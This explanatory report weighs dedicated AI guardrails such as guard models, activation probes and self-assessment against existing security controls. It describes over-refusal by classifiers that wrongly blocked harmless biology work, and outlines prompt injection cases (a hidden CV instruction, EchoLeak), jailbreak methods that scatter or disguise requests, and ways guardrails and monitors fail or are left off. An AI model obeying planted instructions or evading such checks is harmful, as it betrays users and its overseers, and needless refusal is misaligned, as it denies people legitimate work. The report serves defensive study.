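# Dedicated guardrails or existing security controls for generative AI

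## Guardrails, existing controls and the two kinds of harm

A generative AI application, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a program that handles email, is software that sends text to a large language model and uses the output. A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Most of these applications involve a provider, which develops and supplies the model, and a deployer, which builds or runs the application.

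A generative AI model can produce harmful text, and outsiders can influence what it does, so builders put protection around it. Some add guardrails, which are components that inspect the model's inputs or outputs and can block them, change them or escalate them to a person. Others rely on existing controls, the security measures that predate generative AI. These include access control (rules about who may read or do what), sandboxing (running a program where it can reach very little else), output encoding (converting text so that a browser displays it instead of running it as code) and logging.

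Many writers use "guardrail" more loosely. *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), an explainer from IBM, which sells AI governance products, counts access controls, encryption and logging as "infrastructure guardrails". By that definition almost every protection is a guardrail, which leaves nothing to disagree about, so the narrower meaning is more useful here.

### The path of one request

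A user might ask an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and decline any meeting that clashes with the calendar. The application places this request after a system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer wrote, and adds the relevant messages and calendar entries. It sends all of this text to the model, which returns either a response for the user or a tool call, meaning a request that other software perform an action, such as sending an email. Ordinary code carries out the call and appends the result to the text, and the model runs again. This repeats until the model returns a response, which the application displays.

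An agent is a model that works through a task with tool calls. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, separates retrieval tools, which only collect information, from execution tools, which write files, send messages or run commands. With an execution tool, a bad output has effects outside the conversation.

Guardrails can sit at almost every step. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, lists checks on the user's input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls and their results, and the final response. Input and output checks are the most common. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a research system for groups of agents, adds a check when a tool is registered. This check matters because a tool's name and description become part of the model's input, and Kim and colleagues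 list them among the places where attackers plant instructions.

Existing controls already occupy many of the same steps.

| Step | What a guardrail can do | What an existing control does |
|---|---|---|
| User's text arrives | Flag a harmful request, mask personal data | Check the login, limit the number of requests |
| Documents come in | Drop passages that look like planted instructions | Enforce permissions on the mailbox or document store |
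| Model returns a tool call | Judge whether the call fits what the user asked for | Limit what the tool's credentials allow, run the tool in a sandbox |
| Tool result comes back | Scan the result before the model receives it | Restrict which servers the tool may contact |
| Application displays the response | Block or edit harmful text | Encode the output, stop links from loading by themselves |
| Throughout | Record verdicts | Log who did what, and when |

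Guardrails and access rules differ most plainly at the tool call. An access rule allows or refuses a request based on who is making it, the action and the resource. If the assistant's credentials do not cover deleting mail, the mail server refuses the deletion regardless of the surrounding text. This follows the principle security engineers call least privilege, which is to give each user or component only the access its task requires. A guardrail at the same point tries to work out from the text whether the user wanted to send this particular email to this particular person, which an access rule does not check.

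Either sort of check covers only the traffic that passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can reach the outside world. A gateway between the agent and its tool servers receives tool requests in full detail, but network connections that the agent's own code opens directly bypass it. Monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system, records nearly every action but none of the content.

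### Kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrails are fixed rules and patterns. One looks for strings shaped like a credit card number, and another lets the application fetch pages only from a list of approved addresses. Kim and colleagues describe such rules as strict but inflexible, and say they take a lot of human effort to write. Rules can also check tool calls. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail receives the agent's plan, the proposed call and its arguments, and either passes the call, blocks it or sends back corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

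A guard model is a guardrail made from a trained model that classifies text as allowed or not. Meta released an early and much-copied one, Llama Guard, in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the four parts of each query to the model: a list of forbidden categories with plain-language descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the format for the answer. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds a line naming the categories. Judging the two sides separately matters because only one may be harmful. In the paper's example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant recommends stealing one from a zoo. Deployers can rewrite the categories without retraining the model because the categories are part of the query.

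Later guard models extended this design. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, judges text and images together, and has 14 editable categories, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. WildGuard, one of several descendants listed in *ExpGuard* (2026), also detects whether the assistant refused. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced models that reason over a policy the deployer writes and supplies with each check. Most guard models wait for a finished response, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that labels each piece of text as it appears, so the application can cut a response off midway. By September 2026, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) had called content moderation a "load-bearing component" of systems built on language models.

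All of these descend from a tool for judging conversation, which is a poor substitute for judging actions. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) says chat guards treat safety as "a property of text in isolation". *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that erases a disk. Llama Guard's verdict on the command will vary with the words around it, although the important fact is that the command can't be undone. Developers have responded with guard models for agents. The comparison in *UniGuard* (2026) includes one of these, AgentDoG, designed to diagnose whole records of tool use, alongside guard models for chat and for custom written policies.

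Programmable dialogue rules are the remaining family, and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, released in 2023, is the standard early example. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that sits between the user and the model and follows conversation rules that the developer writes in a small language called Colang. For each message, a model first restates what the user said as a short standard phrase. If the phrase matches a rule, ordinary code picks the next step from that rule. If nothing matches, the model chooses the step. The model then writes a reply that fits the step. For example, a developer who wants to block talk of politics writes a rule that sends political questions to the step "inform cannot answer". The rule is fixed, but whether it applies depends on how a model restates the message, so the system is less predictable than its written rules suggest.

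NeMo Guardrails has changed since 2023. Its original moderation checks asked a general-purpose model whether a message was acceptable. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* now describes an optional engine that runs dedicated guardrail models on inputs and outputs in parallel. "Execution rails", which in 2023 were mostly custom checks on the model's text, now also validate tool calls. Ge (2026) writes in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* that Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails cannot intercept tool calls, but this description fits the 2023 designs better than NVIDIA's current one.

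Safety training differs from all of these because the provider adjusts the model itself so that it tends to refuse harmful requests. A guardrail is a separate program that can stop text the model has already written. Rebedea and colleagues call the results of training "embedded" rails, which a deployer cannot easily change, and recommend using them together with programmable ones. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that most closed models that providers serve over the internet come with some built-in safety mechanism, such as an input or output filter. A user who gets a refusal therefore often cannot tell whether training or a filter produced it. A deployer who downloads an open model and runs it alone gets the training but has to supply the filter.

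Checks also differ in how predictable they are. A deterministic control is a rule in ordinary code, such as "this account may not send mail outside the company", that gives the same verdict every time on the same request. A guard model is probabilistic. Llama Guard's score, for example, is the probability it assigns to the first word of its answer, and the deployer sets the score at which the application blocks something. A stricter setting catches more harmful text but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. An engineer can configure a guard model to give the same verdict every time on identical text, but nobody can list in advance which rewordings it will let through.

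Roughly speaking, guardrails are probabilistic checks and existing controls are deterministic ones, but there are exceptions on both sides. A list of approved web addresses is deterministic even when it is part of a guardrail product, and email providers ran probabilistic spam filters long before chatbots. A rule can also be deterministic without being effective. If a filter always blocks one suspicious phrase, an attacker can get past it by using another. This is a crude adaptive attack, meaning one adjusted to the particular defence it faces.

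### Instructions and data in one sequence

The email assistant needs protection from the messages it handles because the model receives them in the same sequence as its instructions. Before the model runs, the application breaks all the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and puts them in a single sequence. That sequence contains the deployer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email, with labels marking which is which. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the model should treat material from tools as information, never as commands.

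The labels are a convention the model learned in training, and no separate mechanism enforces them. Ye and colleagues found that models judge where a passage came from largely by how it sounds, even when its label gives a different source. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasted language models in December 2025 with databases, where engineers can keep commands and data apart. In a language model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'".

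Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The attack is indirect because the candidate never uses the recruiter's system. Developers can make such attacks less likely to succeed by training the model to favour genuine instructions or by marking untrusted text more clearly, but neither method creates an enforced boundary between instructions and untrusted text.

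Security engineers have an older term, "confused deputy", for a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing them. Here, the email assistant can read the whole mailbox and the stranger cannot, so the stranger tries to use the assistant's access. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will fully solve the problem.

A jailbreak is a way for a user to make a model give output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. People often use the term interchangeably with "prompt injection", which annoys Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his test, which is whether an application joins trusted and untrusted text. If it does not, the attack is only on the model's own safeguards and is not prompt injection. OWASP, a foundation that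 publishes lists of common software weaknesses, instead classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 entry, cited here in the Japanese translation *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*.

Willison's distinction is more useful for choosing defences because it is based on who the attacker is. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect prompt injection, where the attacker is someone whose text the application picked up. Warning users or asking for their consent can therefore help against indirect prompt injection but is pointless against a jailbreak. Jailbreaks also vary in how many questions they work on. The most worrying is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain, because the attacker does not need a new one for each question.

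### Content harm and action harm

Two cases recur in the debate. In one, a user asks a chatbot for dangerous information, such as working instructions for a weapon. If the chatbot supplies it, the result is content harm, in which the generated text is itself the damage, complete once the user has read it. The request breaks no access rule, because the user has a valid account, the model has permission to write text, and the application is meant to display it. Existing controls can restrict who gets an account and record what happened, but stopping the answer while still serving the user requires something that takes account of what the words mean.

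In the other case, the email assistant processes a message from a stranger that contains planted instructions to forward private documents. If the assistant complies, the result is action harm, which is harm done by what the application does with the model's output. The words may be entirely bland, since such an assistant sends emails with attachments all day. The harm depends on who receives the attachment and who gave the instruction. The attack succeeds only if the message reaches the model, the model follows it, the assistant's credentials cover both the documents and the sending, and the network lets the email out. A defender can stop the attack at any of these points, and restricting the credentials or the network requires no judgement about language. Kim and colleagues recount one such attack, EchoLeak, in which a malicious document in a company email led an assistant to send sensitive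 data to an attacker's server without any action by the user.

Ge makes much the same division, between content safety and execution safety, and holds that a complete system needs both. The division is not always clear. An assistant that sends a threatening email does both kinds of harm. A chatbot with no tools can still leak data if its response includes a web address containing private details and the application loads that address automatically. The fix for that leak belongs in the code that displays the response.

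### What "dedicated" and "folded in" can mean

Someone who calls for dedicated protection may want a separate component in the request path, a separate product from a vendor, or a separate team with its own budget. A company can easily have one of these without the others. Its ordinary security team can run an open guard model without buying anything, and a product sold as an AI firewall may contain little beyond address lists and permission rules. Having separate teams also creates difficulties. François and colleagues report that people in trust and safety, who moderate online platforms, and people in responsible AI use different terms and different lists of harms, and share too little of what they learn.

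"Folded in" is just as loose a term, and can mean reusing old tools. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues looked at existing services for moderating online posts. They found that those services did not distinguish a user's message from an assistant's, enforced one fixed policy, could not be retrained by the deployer, and ran on small models. They had reason to dwell on the faults because they were presenting a replacement, but the first fault does make these services a poor fit for a chatbot.

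It can also mean reusing old principles in new software. For example, information-flow control tracks where data came from and enforces rules on where it may go. The idea is decades old, but the systems that apply it to agents are recent, so a builder who adopts one is folding in the principle while installing a new component. Or it can mean reusing an old security catalogue. A control overlay is a set of controls from such a catalogue, tailored to one kind of system, and an overlay for AI applications could include a guard model. An auditor would then consider the guard model folded in, even though the engineer installing it would call it dedicated.

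The technical disagreement is about components. If an application already has the permissions, isolation, encoding and logs that any careful deployer would give it, how much content harm and how much action harm does a guardrail prevent when attackers adapt to it? How much does the guardrail cost, how much delay does it add, and how many harmless requests does it refuse? Who should build the guardrail, run it and answer for its failures is a separate question, which a deployer can answer differently for the chatbot and the email assistant.

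## The case for dedicated guardrails

A chemistry student and someone planning a poisoning can have identical accounts with the same chatbot. With access rules alone, the deployer can only admit both or neither. Supporters of dedicated guardrails therefore argue that deployers need a component that allows the student's homework question and blocks the other person's question about purifying a restricted chemical.

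Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells its strongest model in two forms for this reason. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic says allow it to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply. With access control alone, Anthropic could vet customers for the model but could not safely offer it to the general public.

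The argument is most developed for weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked what a person without scientific training would need from a model to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The model would have to help with nearly every step, in detail, and be reliably right, because a novice can't check its answers. A universal jailbreak provides that much help but a single lucky bypass does not, so the team designed its defence specifically against universal jailbreaks.

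Sharma and colleagues illustrate the effect with a process of many independent steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. They took that figure from their most successful tester. If the process has ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and they offer the model only as an illustration. Still, it shows why a guardrail that sometimes fails could be worth having.

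### Training a classifier from written rules

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's guard models. They are named after their "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what isn't. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The allowed list includes common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that the allowed list was essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

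The training examples are synthetic. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to assist but not to refuse, writes questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by putting them into known jailbreak styles, and another model generates new attacks. The team adds harmless text and trains language models on the whole collection to distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

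Unlike Llama Guard's editable categories, Anthropic's rules take effect through training, so changing them requires new data and retraining. But a classifier trained for one job can be smaller and cheaper to run than a general model that works from instructions.

The first version used two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt. The other estimated, after every token of the response, how likely the full response was to be harmful, and stopped the response if the estimate passed a threshold.

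### Two tests of the first version

Sharma and colleagues tested two different systems. The first was a prototype that they opened to human attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that drew out answers to ten forbidden questions. The participants knew how the system was built and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product.

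The second system was practical to run. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. It used smaller classifiers, covered only chemical weapons and was tested against automated attacks, including kinds it had not been trained on. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attacks on a Claude model with ordinary safety training from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

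The system that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing was too strict to use, and the usable one had undergone only automated tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in checking a user's prompts and the model's responses separately. An attacker can scatter a harmful request through innocent-looking text, or have the model answer in disguised terms that make sense only alongside the prompt. These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues still see a risk, because the size of the difference between the two attacks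 suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's performance less.

The first change was an exchange classifier, a single model that checks the prompt alone and then, after each batch of tokens, checks the response so far together with the prompt. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack strategy got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run because a larger model had to process every response.

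The second change was a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so the first stage can be oversensitive without annoying users. About 10% of traffic went to the second stage. Together with newer models and faster software, the cascade cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it ran on every exchange.

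The third change made the first stage almost free. As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns those numbers into a score:

$$p(y=1 \mid x_{1:t}) = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

The left side is the probability that the exchange is harmful ($y=1$), given its first $t$ tokens ($x_{1:t}$). On the right, $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, taken from every layer of the model and joined end to end. $W$ is a list of weights, one for each activation, and $W^\top \psi_t$ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Adding the constant $b$ gives the logit, which the sigmoid function, $\sigma$, converts into a number between 0 and 1. A logit of zero gives a probability of 50%, and larger logits give higher probabilities. Training sets both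 $W$ and $b$.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate guard model would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The probe's training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score a response while it is still being generated. Two exchanges can open with the same harmless sentences and only one of them become dangerous, so ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most of the weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score was highest. The probe then incurred almost no penalty for scoring the opening of a dangerous exchange as harmless, but a large one for a confident alarm in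 a harmless exchange. The researchers also averaged the logit over 16 tokens so that a single odd token could not cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks. This nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, although the probe flagged harmless science questions more often. The two together did much better than either alone because they tended to miss different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues chose how to weight the two using the same attacks they scored them on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

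In the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier. For that 5.5%, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

### How much the tests prove

Cunningham and colleagues tested all four designs in the same general way.

| Design | Compute (first design = 100) | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
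|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The firmest result is the drop in computing overhead. Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. Overhead that low is no longer much of an objection for a provider that runs its own models.

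Refusals fell, but by less than Anthropic's account suggests. The company describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from the 2025 test, which used different classifiers and a small sample. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and ran it on live traffic, it refused 0.073% of requests, so the redesign accounts for a drop of about a third. The 0.05% rate is still low, and it includes any requests the system was right to refuse, so wrongful refusals made up no more than one request in 2,000.

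The gain in robustness is harder to establish because the counts are so small. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time, assuming that attempts succeed independently. However, the later tests were harder on the defence because Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers practice questions and the grading criteria. The final design is probably stronger than the first, but there is too little data to conclude that it is stronger than the exchange classifier alone.

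Whether testers found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues report none because no tester of the final system found one strategy that got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Elsewhere in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The single high-risk vulnerability drew answers to at least six of the eight, so it would seem to qualify under this definition.

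The best reason for caution is in a footnote about the two-stage cascade. Bounty hunters had made 569,000 attempts on that version without finding a strategy that got it to answer every question. Expert testers working outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's clean record rests on about a third as many attempts, so it may reflect the testers as much as the system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also attacked some versions of the system, as did its American counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI. Cunningham and colleagues thank all three but do not publish the results.

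### Whether safety training could do the job alone

A provider could train the model to refuse harmful requests instead of adding a separate guardrail. Training adds no overhead to each request, applies wherever the model is deployed, and can't be left switched off by mistake. Advocates of guardrails usually respond by citing the 86% figure, since the model those attacks got through already had safety training.

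Sharma and colleagues kept only attack prompts that worked on a model without safety training. The 86% therefore means that safety training stopped about one in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, not that a typical jailbreak has an 86% chance of succeeding.

They also ran a random sample of their human testers' prompts against different combinations of defences. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time with no safety training and 14% with it. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many testers had reworded their questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer addressed the original questions. Even so, the classifiers reduced the success rate far more than the training did.

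Training has improved a great deal since 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures measure the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar jailbreak tests, run without the classifiers that protect the model in use. Half the prompts in the fixed test sets came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training, so Astra wasn't simply recognising attacks it had met before. The comparison is somewhat unfair to earlier GPT models, because OpenAI designed the prompts to break them. Training also helped against indirect prompt injection, where Astra's rate of resisting OpenAI's automated attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

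Advocates of training alone can therefore fairly say that the 86% applies to an older generation of models. But a model that refuses 91.5% of jailbreak attempts still complies with about one in twelve, and an attacker can usually try again.

Refusals can also get worse from one version to the next. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the separate biology classifiers turned off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, whereas comparable early versions of previous models had refused. Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

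*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), notes that OpenAI saw something similar when both models' resistance to jailbreaks declined, and adjusted their refusal boundaries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of agent tests, run without Anthropic's production safeguards. Opus 5.5 also helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than the others did.

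These cases are a better argument for a separate guardrail than the 86% is. A provider retrains its models every few months to make them more capable and helpful, and some of that work can unintentionally weaken refusals. A guardrail trained separately is unlikely to weaken at the same time. The SecureBio case also supports the other side to some extent, since more work on the model fixed the fault before launch. But SecureBio had to find the fault first, and the classifiers would have compensated for the fault if nobody had found it.

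### A guardrail inside the model

A probe is harder to call a dedicated component than Llama Guard, which is a separate program that anyone can put in front of any model. A probe is a small calculation attached to the model it guards, and it works only with that model.

Because a probe reads the model's activations, only whoever runs the model can use one. A deployer who buys access to Claude or GPT over the internet receives text but not the activations, so they can add an external guard model but have to rely on the provider for anything like Anthropic's first stage. The weights in $W$ also fit only one particular model, so the provider has to train a new probe for each release.

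The probe is also less independent than a separate guard model. If the guarded model misinterprets a disguised request, its activations may not contain the signal the probe needs. Anthropic argues instead that an attacker can trick a model into writing something harmful much more easily than into changing how it represents the request internally. The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. The probe and the external classifier made different mistakes on recorded attacks, but the human testers attacked the complete system through its ordinary interface, so their results can't be used to separate the probe's contribution from the classifier's.

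OpenAI also added classifiers that work on activations when it released GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a different purpose, catching misbehaviour by the company's own models during internal use. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews what they flag, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

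Anthropic has since had the guarded model do the assessing itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses that asks Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude returns a brief verdict on the type of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the results of processing the conversation are still in memory. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger separate classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues say it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that their other methods missed.

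A 1% false positive rate is acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine further, but much too high for blocking responses, since the final classifier system refused only 0.05% of all traffic. Self-assessment also has a weakness, because the text that misled the model is still part of its input during the assessment.

Self-assessment is still a guardrail, although it has no component of its own. Its dedicated part is the verdict, which is separate from the response the user receives. To escape notice, an attacker has to get both a harmful response and a clean verdict from the same conversation. The argument therefore depends less on whether the guardrail is a separate program than on whether it fails on the same inputs as the model.

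### Guardrails in use in 2026

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that Fable queries on some topics would go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A user whose harmless question triggers the safeguards therefore gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the classifiers refused only 0.05% of requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's safeguards cover cybersecurity as well as weapons. Still, a low refusal rate on one model doesn't guarantee a low rate on a more capable one, where the provider wants a wider safety margin.

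One advantage of dedicated guardrails is that developers can add them quickly. A jailbreak technique for Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, and the model returned at the start of July with a new classifier. Anthropic added it within about three weeks of the model's launch. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. However, Anthropic already knew about the technique, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

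*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% because so many had stopped harmless requests. The company kept the blocks on virology, toxicology and other work that could serve either medicine or weapons. A cut that large means the original setting had been turning away many legitimate biologists.

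By September, Anthropic was openly accepting some wrongful blocks for the sake of safety. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 warns that the classifiers will still block some harmless and borderline uses, though fewer than Fable 5 did at launch. Opus 5.5 also had a wider safety margin temporarily while Anthropic worked on its false positives. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the most serious grade, in either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

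OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and later detection of misuse. The classifiers also monitor Astra's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Refusals therefore depend on both who the user is and what the request means, which access control and guardrails would otherwise handle separately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sandboxing alongside model training, blocking safeguards and monitoring, so the company doesn't regard its classifiers as a replacement for isolation.

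A guardrail that is separate from the model can also be inactive where it should be running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were inactive for 11 months of exchanges between its models and contractors. Safety training would have stayed in place because it is part of the model. A smaller lapse occurred during the first bug bounty, when a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. The tester who benefited appeared at first to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers did not misjudge any text in either case. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the software around a classifier needs end-to-end testing, like any other security system.

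## The case for existing security controls

In 2023, Lai and Spring, two officials at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, argued that makers of AI should begin with the security practices that already apply to other software. "AI is a type of software system," they wrote in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*.

Their examples are mundane. Programs that open model files should guard against files that contain executable code, and flaws in AI products should get the same kind of public reference numbers as flaws in other products. They also point out that an attacker can change a model's output without tricking the model, by breaking into the server that runs it, which attackers already know how to do. Protections specific to AI therefore matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

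This is an argument about what to do first. Lai and Spring accept that some AI-specific problems will remain afterwards, and give the examples of inputs that make a car misread the road or hide an object from a security camera. They were not writing about assistants that can both read email from strangers and send email.

CISA repeated this position in May 2026, as one of six agencies from five countries behind the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their established cybersecurity frameworks, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". They consider guard models compatible with this approach, and also recommend prompt injection filters, layered guardrails and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy.

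Other supporters of existing controls make the stronger claim that the model should be treated as an untrusted part of the application, so security depends mainly on what the surrounding system lets it do.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

In an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the fullest reasons for distrusting the model. He starts with SQL injection, an attack on databases that security engineers have known about for nearly 30 years. Applications use SQL to query databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name, and its programmer builds each query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then change what the query does, and perhaps read or alter the whole database.

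Engineers solved this with parameterised queries. The application sends the database a query with a blank where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database works out what the command is before it fills in the blank, so it can only treat the visitor's text as a name to look for, and nobody has to recognise an attack. Other old flaws have similar fixes. Some ARM processors, for instance, can tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the difference in hardware.

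A language model receives its instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, with no separate place for data. David C therefore describes it as a confused deputy, a privileged program that can be tricked into misusing its access. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. A model can't make that check reliably, because its evidence about who is asking is also text. David C advises designers to stop looking for a cure and instead reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. To estimate the impact, they should assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

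This is why he puts most weight on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards that constrain the actions of the system". He sees some value in making attacks harder, but warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases and against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. He also recommends detailed logs, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, and a run of failed tool calls may reveal those attempts early.

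The most debatable step is his prediction that prompt injection will probably never be completely fixed. But even GPT-6 Astra, which resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's automated attacks, let through about one in 480, and an attacker can easily send another email. Parameterised queries have no comparable failure rate, because the visitor's text can't become a command however often the attacker tries.

### Treating the model as untrusted

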